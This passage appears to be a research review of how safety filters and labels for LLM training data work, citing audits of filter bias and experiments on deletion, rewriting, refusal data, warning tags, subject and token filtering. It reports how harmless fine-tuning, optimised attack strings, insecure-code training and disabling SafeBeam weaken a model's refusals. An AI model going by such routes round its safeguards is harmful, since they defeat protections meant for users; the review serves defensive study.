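| Dolma hate classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
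| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

Under each of the five safety filters, a group of women lost the most mentions. The content of the sentences partly explains this. Among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the top five before filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that such removals aren't necessarily harmful. Their method covers only people with a Wikidata entry, so it can't measure how the filters affect text about anyone else.

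The safety filters often flagged different sentences. Profanity-check, a small open-source classifier, flagged only 36% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged. A curator who swaps one for the other therefore changes which text is removed as well as how much.

The last two rows are quality filters, which keep documents that resemble a trusted collection. They were worse at removing toxic text than deleting sentences at random would have been. The Reddit-based filter, for example, removed 45% of all sentences but only 31% of those that the safety filters had flagged.

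### Seven systems on the same sentences

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, published in June 2026, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues compared four pretraining filters with three guardrail models. They drew sentences from about 103,000 English documents in Common Crawl and picked out mentions of gender and regional origin. The filters were the C4 word list, the HateBase slur list, the Dolma classifier and HateBERT, a model further trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The guardrails were Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, each with about 8 billion parameters.

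The table shows the share of sentences that each system flagged:

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| HateBase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
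| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The word list and all three guardrails flagged transgender mentions much more often than cisgender ones, and mentions of women more often than mentions of men. But Llama Guard and MD-Judge flagged non-binary mentions slightly less often than mentions of men.

The guardrails agreed with the word list more than with any other filter. Cohen's kappa with the list was 0.50 for both Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, and 0.25 for Llama Guard. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well with each other (0.60), while Llama Guard agreed less with either (0.34 and 0.30). The audit's explanation for Llama Guard's lower agreement is that its categories come from Meta's usage policy and give a lot of weight to privacy and intellectual property.

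These flag rates are much higher than they would be on an ordinary crawl, where the same word list removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of mentions in the 2025 benchmark. According to the audit, the rates cover only sentences that at least one filter had flagged. That can't be quite right, because the four filters' rates for cisgender mentions would then have to total at least 100%, and they total 77%. The reported set sizes are also inconsistent. The rates are therefore useful for little beyond comparing groups within this collection.

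Even that comparison doesn't establish bias, since the sentences about one group may really contain more pornography. The word list consists largely of sexual terms. Suppose Llama Guard flagged only sentences with a listed word, and flagged the same share of them for both groups. To reach its 21.5% rate for cisgender mentions, it would have to flag 44% of the sentences with a listed word, which predicts a rate of 34% for transgender mentions. Sexual vocabulary would then explain about three quarters of the gap. A similar calculation, which also allows for flags on other sentences, can explain the whole gap for MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard.

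A sentence with a sexual word may come from a pornographic site or a clinic's advice page, and the audit doesn't report how many flagged sentences about each group were actually harmful.

The most extreme result, for mentions of Central Americans, is also the least convincing. The word list flagged 99.3% of these mentions, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama Guard 95.9%, while the Dolma classifier flagged 8.1%. Rates this close to 100% seem to come from a few pornographic sites that repeat the same phrases. The confidence intervals treat every sentence as independent, so such repetition would make the rates look more certain than they are.

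### What two readers would have kept

Two linguistics undergraduates then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They could also describe the harms of keeping it and of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged.

The researchers grouped the students' written reasons into pairs. The numbers are counts of sentences.

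| Subject | Reason to remove | Reason to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Sex work | Treats sex workers as a commodity (41) | Makes sex workers visible (22) |
| Race | Reduces people to racial objects (32) | Represents a group (37) |
| Politics | Slanted framing (17) | Expresses a political view (54) |
| Risk | Invites risky behaviour (35) | Gives practical information (76) |
| Hate | Hate speech or discrimination (14) | First-person testimony (16) |

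Some of these decisions are hard to reconcile. Of two advertisements that all three guardrails had flagged, one for webcam performers counted as commodification, while one for call girls in Hyderabad counted as visibility because some sex workers might feel unrepresented without it. An annotator objected to another escort's advertisement on racial grounds, although the sentence as printed mentions neither race nor nationality.

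The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, so the two percentages don't estimate how often the systems are wrong on the web. A sentence that only one type of system flags is probably milder than one that both flag. The researchers also counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe, so its doubtful cases counted as errors whenever the students wanted to keep the text.

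The students' agreement was moderate: they gave the same answer for 85% of sentences, with a kappa of 0.46. If they removed text at similar rates, these figures imply that each removed about 17% of the 500 sentences, that both removed the same 9%, and that at least one removed 24%. The share of text "kept" therefore depends heavily on how the researchers counted split votes, which they don't describe.

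The students judged whether to remove a document after seeing only one sentence from it. If they had read the full text, they could have chosen to remove a vile page whose sentence was mild, or to keep a careful history whose sentence was ugly.

A fairly modest finding still holds despite these caveats, which is that two careful readers wanted to keep most of the 500 sentences, however split votes are counted, and an automatic system would have deleted many of them. These included ordinary cultural criticism, such as a sentence about a Black woman singing about sex in the early 1970s and another describing a lesbian character and a drag queen in a story. The large disagreements between systems also hold, because they don't depend on the students. The audit is good evidence that filters react to vocabulary more than to meaning, but much weaker evidence of how many harmless pages about any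 particular group they remove.

### What gets through

The same audit looked for harm that all four filters had missed. Of 257,210 sentences that no filter flagged, each guardrail model marked between 3,921 and 10,800 as unsafe. More than two thirds of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property or privacy. Qwen3Guard's largest categories were non-violent crime and politically sensitive topics. Three quarters of MD-Judge's flags (2,948 sentences) were for toxicity and harmful representation, which three of the four filters were supposed to catch.

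These flagged sentences can't all be real misses. The students would have kept nine in ten of the guardrail-flagged sentences they read, so flags from the same guardrails aren't proof of harm here either. If that rate applied to the 2,948 sentences MD-Judge flagged, about 300 would be worth removing.

One sentence that passed the filters tells people who have downloaded a cracked program to switch off their antivirus software and firewall. This advice could harm a reader, but the filters were built to find only slurs, insults and sexual words, and the sentence contains none. The advertisement for cannabis sweets passed for the same reason. Both advertisements for sex work also passed, since sellers can make their meaning clear without using the listed words.

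Word lists also miss altered spellings. Deas and colleagues' annotators read texts in African American Language that had passed C4's word filter and judged 29% inappropriate for a language model to generate. Many contained listed words with a changed letter or asterisks. The percentage is rough because the annotators agreed only slightly about what was inappropriate, but the misspellings are easy to verify.

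Personal data usually needs a separate tool, which may cover very little. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an openly documented Swiss language model, describes a step that replaces email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers with markers. A simple program can find these identifiers because they follow fixed patterns, but a home address or a named person's diagnosis has no such pattern and stays in the text. The developers skipped this step for code and mathematics because it produced too many false matches.

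An older example is LAION-2B-en, a collection of about two billion images with the captions that web pages attach to them. Its creators gave each image an NSFW score and recommended removing those at 0.5 or above. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, ran a hate speech detector on a sample of the captions. It rated 0.24% of captions as probably hateful among images that passed the filter, and about 6% among images that failed. Some captions describing sexual violence against women accompanied inoffensive pictures.

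The classifier had seen only the images, so it could not judge the captions. A rate of 0.24% across two billion pairs could amount to more than four million captions. Birhane and colleagues also relied on an automatic detector, so some of those captions may be harmless.

In each case, the miss follows from what the tool was designed to do:

| What passes | Tool | What it was built to find |
|---|---|---|
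| Instructions for using cracked software | The audit's four filters | Slurs, abuse and sexual words |
| Advertisements for cannabis sweets or sex work | The audit's four filters | Slurs, abuse and sexual words |
| Obscenities with altered spelling | C4 word list | Exact words |
| Home addresses and medical details | Apertus's personal data step | Three kinds of number or address |
| Hateful captions | LAION's NSFW classifier | Explicit images |

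A lower threshold wouldn't help with any of these. A curator who wants to catch them has to add a tool or a category.

### Languages other than English

All four studies of people and dialects cover only English. The best evidence for other languages is about how little gets filtered. The word list used for C4 exists in 28 languages, and Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) counted the entries for nine of them in *Getting Your Indices in a Row*. English has 403, Italian 168, French 91, German 66, Thai 31 and Filipino 14. A shorter list wrongly removes fewer harmless pages but misses more abuse.

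Apertus's training data covers 1,811 languages, but its developers trained toxicity classifiers for only nine. They applied no quality or toxicity filter outside the 20 languages with the most data, because the rest had so little text. Those languages still get some protection against pornography, because the curators of the source corpus applied a blocklist of adult-site addresses before separating the text by language (*FineWeb2*, 2025). The blocklist can't catch hate speech on a news site's comment page.

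A tool that supports a language may still work poorly in it. *Baszta* (2026) cites a test on real messages from Polish chatbot users, in which 11.4% of the flags from the smallest version of Qwen3Guard were correct, compared with 77.7% for Bielik Guard, a model built for Polish. Harmful messages made up only a few percent of the traffic, which lowers precision for any model that flags a lot. Qwen3Guard also covers more kinds of harm, so some of its apparent errors may be text that the Polish scheme doesn't count as harmful. The gap is still large enough to justify checking a multilingual annotator on a few hundred pages in each important language.

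Classifiers can also fail on kinds of text they weren't made for. When Arnett and colleagues tried a toxicity classifier made for web text on old books and newspapers, it gave higher scores to passages with many capital letters or with words such as "fear" and "army". Apertus's developers did the reverse, training their web classifiers mainly on Arnett and colleagues' labels for historical texts. *Common Corpus* (2025) warns that a classifier trained on these labels may not work on web text without adaptation.

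### Do more levels help?

More levels can reduce wrongful removal by allowing a middle label for text that discusses a harmful topic without being harmful itself. A news report that quotes a slur, for example, can be labelled "mild concerns" instead of "unsafe". This protects the report only if the annotator recognises the quotation and the curator keeps documents at that level.

Most of the documents that Minder and colleagues' six-level classifier labelled "severe" (level 5) were benign, so a filter that removed them would mostly discard harmless text. When Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, relabelled samples from the two levels below, it lowered the score of 85% of the documents at level 3 and 98% of those at level 4. The order of the levels did carry some information, since Opus found severe text in 2.7% of the level 5 sample and in 0.3% of the other two. But levels 3 and 4 hardly differed,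 so a curator would have had little reason to keep one and delete the other.

Apertus's developers had few toxic examples to learn from, so they counted any text with a total above 0 on Arnett and colleagues' five scores as toxic. The model that produced most of the scores was very sensitive to descriptions of violence, so an account of a battle could easily get the same label as a call for murder.

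They then removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language, regardless of how much toxic text the language contains. If 2% of the documents in a language are toxic, at least three fifths of what the filter deletes is harmless. If 8% are toxic, at least three eighths of the toxic documents remain. The four original levels don't affect either result.

Curators who want the levels to protect topical text have to use them in the final decision, and then read some of what the filter deleted. The most useful pages to read mention groups and subjects on which filters have failed before, such as gay and transgender people, sexual health and racism. A random sample of deletions would contain too few of these pages.

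Extra levels help much less with the text that the labels miss. A perfect scale for hate and obscenity would still pass the advice to switch off antivirus software, because that advice is neither hateful nor obscene. The five-level scale could catch it under "harmful", which covers dangerous how-to guides. But its definitions don't mention software, and an annotator thinking of physical danger might well call the page safe. A sixth level would not change that, but adding a line about malicious or unsafe computer instructions to the rubric probably would.

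## What happens to a model when its training text is filtered or tagged by level?

A safety label affects a model only through what the curator does with the labelled text. Deleting unpleasant text has had mixed results in experiments. The models that best resisted harmful requests had trained on such text after it was rewritten or tagged. Deleting text about a dangerous subject has worked much better, but much of that text may count as safe on a severity scale.

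### Six things to do with a labelled document

The table lists the main options. The last column is a suggestion based on the five-level definitions, not a tested policy.

| Action | What the model trains on | Levels it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The document as written | Safe, mild concerns |
| Sample less | The same document, fewer times | Mild concerns, NSFW |
| Tag | The document with warning markers | NSFW, harmful |
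| Rewrite with context | A new text on the same subject | Mild concerns, or harmful text with facts worth keeping |
| Turn into a refusal example | A dialogue in which an assistant declines a request | Harmful |
| Delete | Nothing | Illegal, dangerous instructions |

Developers already commonly sample training text by quality level. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection sorted English web text into 20 quality tiers for its Beam model, kept the best nine and repeated the best of those about twice. A curator could use the same method to train a model on some NSFW text, but less than the web contains.

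### Deletion alone

Early experiments mostly tested deletion. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on filtered versions of the corpora C4 and the Pile. They removed every document that Perspective API scored above a threshold, and lowered the threshold in steps. The table shows their results for the Pile, as percentage changes from a model trained on the full dataset.

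| Share of text kept | Toxic output | Ability to recognise toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| 99.1% | −1.9% | −0.5% |
| 97.4% | −9.2% | −0.9% |
| 90.8% | −18.1% | −1.0% |
| 80.7% | −26.7% | −1.6% |
| 60.1% | −31.1% | −2.7% |

Stricter filtering made the models' output less toxic but also made the models worse at recognising toxic text. The loss in recognition was small, but it remained after the researchers fine-tuned each model on the recognition tasks. They also tried the opposite on C4, removing the 8% of text with the lowest toxicity scores. Compared with a model trained on the full corpus, the model trained on the remaining text was 1.4% better at recognising toxicity, and its output was 15.6% more toxic.

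Removing the first 9% of the text produced more than half of the reduction in toxic output. C4's word list removed 29% of the Pile for about the same effect as a Perspective threshold that removed 19%. When applied to C4, the strictest threshold also lowered scores on unrelated question-answering tests by 2.7%, though Longpre and colleagues note that this may be because the model had less text to learn from.

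The reduction in toxic output may be somewhat overstated, because Perspective API both filtered the training text and scored the output. The reduction is also an average of three tests, and on toxic prompts the toxicity score fell only from 88.9 to 78.5, so even the most heavily filtered model usually continued abusive text in the same style.

### Rewriting, refusing and explaining

Maini and colleagues compared deletion with its alternatives by training models of 1.7 billion parameters. They followed the recipe of SmolLM2, a small open model trained on educational web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic text, and handled each web page according to its score on the 0-to-5 rubric.

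Llama 3.1-8B, a language model, rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3 as podcasts, classroom lectures and other formats, adding an explanation of why the subject was sensitive. The rewrites total about 100 billion tokens. In the refusal dialogues made from pages that scored 4 or 5, the assistant explains why it is declining and, where possible, suggests an alternative. Llama then turned those dialogues into articles about the ethics involved, which the researchers call moral education.

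Rewriting can lose or distort the facts it is supposed to preserve. In one of the researchers' examples, the original web page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, gives the place and date, and explains that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The new version is a conversation in which a child asks about a postcard "from a long time ago" and a parent explains that lynching was connected to racism. The printed opening leaves out the place and date, and describes the victims hanging from trees, which the original doesn't mention.

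Each model went through the same test:

1. The researchers trained it to follow instructions, using data that included examples of refusing harmful requests.
2. They fine-tuned it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.
3. They gave it harmful requests from four public collections and counted how often it complied.

All the models looked safe before the mathematics fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmless material can erode a model's refusals, and here it nearly quadrupled the ordinary model's attack success rate. The rates below were measured after this step.

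| Training text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |

A model trained on only the safest pages was more likely to comply with harmful requests than one trained on everything. Maini and colleagues think this is because the model had never seen harmful text and so hadn't learned how to respond to it. This fits the earlier finding that filtered models are worse at recognising toxicity.

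### The warning tag

They got their lowest rate, about 8%, by inserting a special marker meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random positions in every passage labelled unsafe. The number of markers equalled 5% of the passage's length, so a 1,000-token passage would get about 50. Safe passages never contained the marker, so the model learned to expect it only near harmful text. Inserting markers at 3% or 10% of the passage's length worked less well.

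A decoding method called SafeBeam then uses the marker to steer the model's answers away from text that would call for a warning. Ordinary beam search develops several possible answers at once and keeps the most probable. At each step, SafeBeam also calculates how likely the marker is to come next after each candidate. It discards the half of the candidates most likely to be followed by the marker and picks the most probable of the rest.

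The tag has to be in the pretraining text to work well. When the researchers used it only in fine-tuning, the attack success rate after the mathematics step was about 30%.

SafeBeam always discards half of the candidates, so it removes some good continuations of a harmless answer, and it must keep some harmful ones when every continuation is harmful. Anyone who downloads the model can also switch SafeBeam off and use ordinary decoding.

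### How far the result can be trusted

The 43.8% figure applies to an unusually strict filter that kept only text suitable for children. Deleting only pages that score 4 or 5 might give a different result, but the comparison doesn't include that policy.

Each step also changed several things at once. The rewritten pages restored missing subjects, but they also added a lot of clean synthetic text. The refusal dialogues resemble the test, in which the model should decline a harmful request, and they might have helped just as much if the researchers had added them to the raw data. The gain credited to each ingredient could also depend on the order in which the researchers added them, so the figures don't show whether moral education matters more or less than rewriting.

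The improvement from 20% to 8% is similarly hard to attribute to the tag alone, because the researchers also changed the decoding method and added some tagged examples to the instruction data.

Models supplied all the labels, and the combined scorer rated many harmless pages as unsafe. As a result, some of the rewritten pages did not need rewriting. This probably weakened the contrast between the recipes, though it also means the method can tolerate a fairly poor scorer.

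It's also hard to tell how much the methods reduce a model's ability. The average over nine standard tests hardly changed, from 42.8% for raw data to 42.9% for the recipe with refusals and moral education. But models this small do badly on some of these tests whatever their training, so their scores have little room to fall. They scored 27 to 29% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where guessing would give 25%, and 19 to 21% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing would give 20%. On the mathematics test, the same recipe scored 4.7%, compared with 7.0% for raw data.

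Attack success measures whether a model complies with a harmful request, not whether its answer would work. A model of this size may agree to explain how to make a weapon and then produce nonsense. These experiments are therefore much better evidence of whether a model will comply with harmful requests than of its knowledge.

### When to start

A curator who rewrites and tags text also has to decide when in pretraining to introduce it. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, using the same data and model size and a budget of 600 billion tokens. They trained on safe text only, then switched to the mixture with rewritten pages and refusals, with or without tags, after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. A fourth model trained on safe text to the end.

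| Stage of testing | Safest start with ordinary decoding | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Under attack by an optimised string added to the request | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

Right after pretraining, the model trained only on safe text was again the least safe under ordinary decoding. This supports the earlier result, but not independently, because the two studies share researchers and data.

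Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning general language before it meets safety material, whereas SafeBeam depends on a strong link between the marker and harmful text, which takes longer to build. They found some support for the idea about SafeBeam, as a simple classifier reading a model's internal activity separated safe from harmful passages most cleanly when tagging had begun at the start.

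Models that switched to the new mixture later also saw less safety material. A model that switched after 20% of training saw 480 billion tokens of the mixture, while one that switched after 60% saw 240 billion. The researchers argue that timing must matter too, because more safety material did not consistently make models safer. But that would also happen if a moderate amount were best, whenever the model saw it. Separating the two explanations would require giving models the same amount of safety material at different times.

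Starting early didn't appear to reduce ability. The average over seven tests was 37.2% with a start at 0% and 36.1% with safe text only. Most of that gap comes from TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, where the scores were 12.7% and 6.0%. A developer who plans to use SafeBeam would therefore do best to tag from the beginning. For ordinary decoding, starting at about 20% is reasonable, but the evidence is thin.

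### Filtering by subject

All of these experiments sort text by how offensive or harmful it looks. *Deep Ignorance* sorts it by subject instead, aiming to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. Three invented pages illustrate the difference:

| Page | 0-to-5 rubric | Biology filter |
|---|---|---|
| Racist rant with threats | 5 | Keeps it |
| Laboratory methods for altering a flu virus, in neutral language | Probably 0 or 1 | Removes it |
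| School lesson on how vaccines protect against pathogens | 0 | Should keep it, but may not |

The laboratory page is dual-use text. It contains no insults, threats or calls for violence, and its tone is the same as that of a page on growing yeast. An annotator with expert knowledge might see that it teaches something harmful and score it 5, but one who relies on tone and topic will probably pass it. But this page matters much more than the rant for a model that might help with a biological weapon.

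The filter has two stages. The first searches for terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 papers on risky biology, and clears any document that contains fewer than two of them. The second uses a small classifier to identify which of the remaining documents are about risky biology. The two stages together used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. In the main phase of training, they used only the word list to avoid missing anything, and it removed 8.4% of documents. In a final phase on selected text, the list alone would have removed 9.4%. Adding the classifier reduced this to 5.0%, which kept nearly half of the documents the list had caught, probably including the school lesson.

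The filtered models did poorly on a public test of risky biology and showed no measurable loss on general tests. They resisted relearning through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning.

The protection does not stop a model from using information in a relevant paper that someone pastes into the prompt or that the model finds with a search tool. Another safeguard, which scrambles the model's processing of harmful text, helped prevent this. But every combination of defences failed when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied documents.

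### Removing words instead of documents

A subject filter that deletes whole documents discards a lot of harmless text, because dangerous or unwanted passages often appear in ordinary pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology knowledge.

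They either masked the medical tokens or removed them. With masking, the model reads the tokens as context but doesn't learn to predict them. Minder and colleagues used a similar method on whole harmful documents. Removal also keeps the model from learning to predict the tokens, but it replaces each one with a blank marker so the model never reads the original. Masking keeps sentences intact, but the model may still learn something from reading the medical words.

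The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as models got larger.

The 7,000-fold figure is probably less certain than it sounds. The smallest model had 61 million parameters, and the largest used about 870 times as much computation, since computation in this kind of training grows roughly with the square of model size. A 7,000-fold difference therefore seems to depend on extending the trend below the smallest model.

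Other tests support the same conclusion without relying on that trend. The filtered models did no better than guessing on two medical exams, but showed no noticeable loss on biology or other subjects. Models trained with token filtering answered common health questions correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, while document filtering had a weaker effect.

After training to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered models also generalised better than the unfiltered one. The opposite happened with toxic text, perhaps because recognising a medical question requires much less knowledge than answering it, while recognising an insult or a veiled threat may require having read many of them.

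These results support different policies for different levels. A model seems to benefit from some exposure to hate speech and abuse when the text comes with context or a warning, but it is better to delete usable technical instructions. A curator can't tell which policy to apply if both kinds of text are labeled only "harmful".

Filtering out a subject also prevents legitimate uses of it. A model with no medical knowledge can't help a patient, and the medical filter would probably remove many words from the clinic's suicide-prevention guide. Rathi and Radford chose medicine only as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, but any real dangerous subject also has legitimate users. Filtering is easier to justify when the subject is narrower.

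### Harmless-looking text that weakens refusals

Some documents change a model in ways that their text doesn't suggest, and a label based on what an annotator sees can't describe these effects. *Follow the Gradient* tests this on Tulu 3, a widely used collection of 939,343 examples for fine-tuning chatbots. Its method calculates each example's gradient, which is the direction in which training on that example would change a model. It then compares these gradients with those of 43,469 unsafe chatbot answers and removes the 20% of examples whose gradients are most similar.

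For comparison, a language model scored the same collection on the 0-to-5 rubric, and the researchers removed the worst-scoring 20%. They fine-tuned three small models on each version and attacked them with optimised strings. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Model | All examples | Rubric scores used | Gradients used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
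| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Filtering by rubric score had almost no effect, while filtering by gradient lowered the attack success rate by 7 to 11 points. Gradient filtering also did best against an attack that steers a model towards a harmful answer over several turns, and it mostly preserved the model's abilities.

The comparison puts the rubric at a disadvantage because Tulu 3 contains little openly harmful text. The rubric filter removed between 15.4% and 15.6% of each of three collections of mathematics problems. Nearly all such problems should score 0, so the near-identical rates suggest that the filter picked them in the random draw that breaks ties. If so, only about 5% of Tulu 3 scored above 0, and about three quarters of what the filter removed was picked at random. The rubric may have correctly identified the few unsafe examples there were.

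The gradient filter tended to remove answers in which a program had crashed, simple requests to write a function, and arithmetic word problems. No safety rubric would flag an arithmetic word problem. The researchers suggest that short, direct tasks may teach a model to comply immediately, but they call these patterns suggestive and don't claim that the patterns cause the weaker refusals.

The method had some success on a case where the harm was already known. Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. When the method used gradients to rank pairs of matching insecure and secure examples, it placed the insecure one closer to the misbehaviour 60% of the time for one model and 87% for another. Both rates are better than chance, but 60% would be a poor basis for deleting individual documents.

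Processing Tulu 3 took about an hour on eight GPUs. At that rate, three billion documents would take roughly 26,000 GPU-hours, and full web pages would take longer. A large developer could afford this, but the experiment covered only fine-tuning data, so it doesn't establish that the same measure would pick out the right pages in a pretraining corpus.

### What propella-1's labels do to a model

When Idahl and colleagues published propella-1 in February 2026, they had not tested its labels by training a model on text selected with them. Such a test would require at least two models trained on the same number of tokens, one with the filter and one without. Gurgurov and colleagues used the labels to build the ReasonXL corpus, but building a corpus does not provide that comparison.

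The results for the 0-to-5 rubric don't carry over directly to the five-level scale. Keeping only "safe" text would resemble the strict policy that raised attack success to 43.8%, but would retain the wine list and perhaps the laboratory page. A useful experiment would compare deleting everything above safe with deleting only the top two levels, since curators are most likely to choose those policies. It would also include a model trained after text is deleted at random, to separate the effect of the labels from the effect of having less text.

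### What developers do now

The methods developers have published are simpler than these experiments. According to Rathi and Radford, most leading developers use basic data filtering as part of their safety work. Two examples from 2026, JD.com's classifier for prohibited content and CuraWeb's safety threshold, both remove the text they catch.

Beam, a more recent example, is a much larger model, with 501 billion parameters and 23.8 trillion training tokens. Reflection removed NSFW text and sensitive personal data from the pretraining corpus, along with near copies, the latter partly to reduce memorisation. The safety section of the *Beam Model Technical Report* does not define NSFW or give the amount removed.

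Reflection describes its later safety training in much more detail. It trained a separate version of the model on harmful requests, attempts to trick the model, and harmless requests that sound alarming, then merged that version with one trained for general ability. The finished model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures reflect the later training as well as the NSFW filter, so they don't measure the filter's effect alone.

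Beam's biology results show what an NSFW filter leaves in place. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of 13 open models, though the next four were within a point. The median score for expert biologists was below 31% on questions matched to their fields. Reflection judged that Beam adds no material risk beyond comparable open models. Almost a quarter of Beam's training tokens came from scientific and technical text, most of which an NSFW filter isn't meant to remove. A filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance* might have lowered the score, but it would also have made Beam less useful to researchers who study those pathogens.
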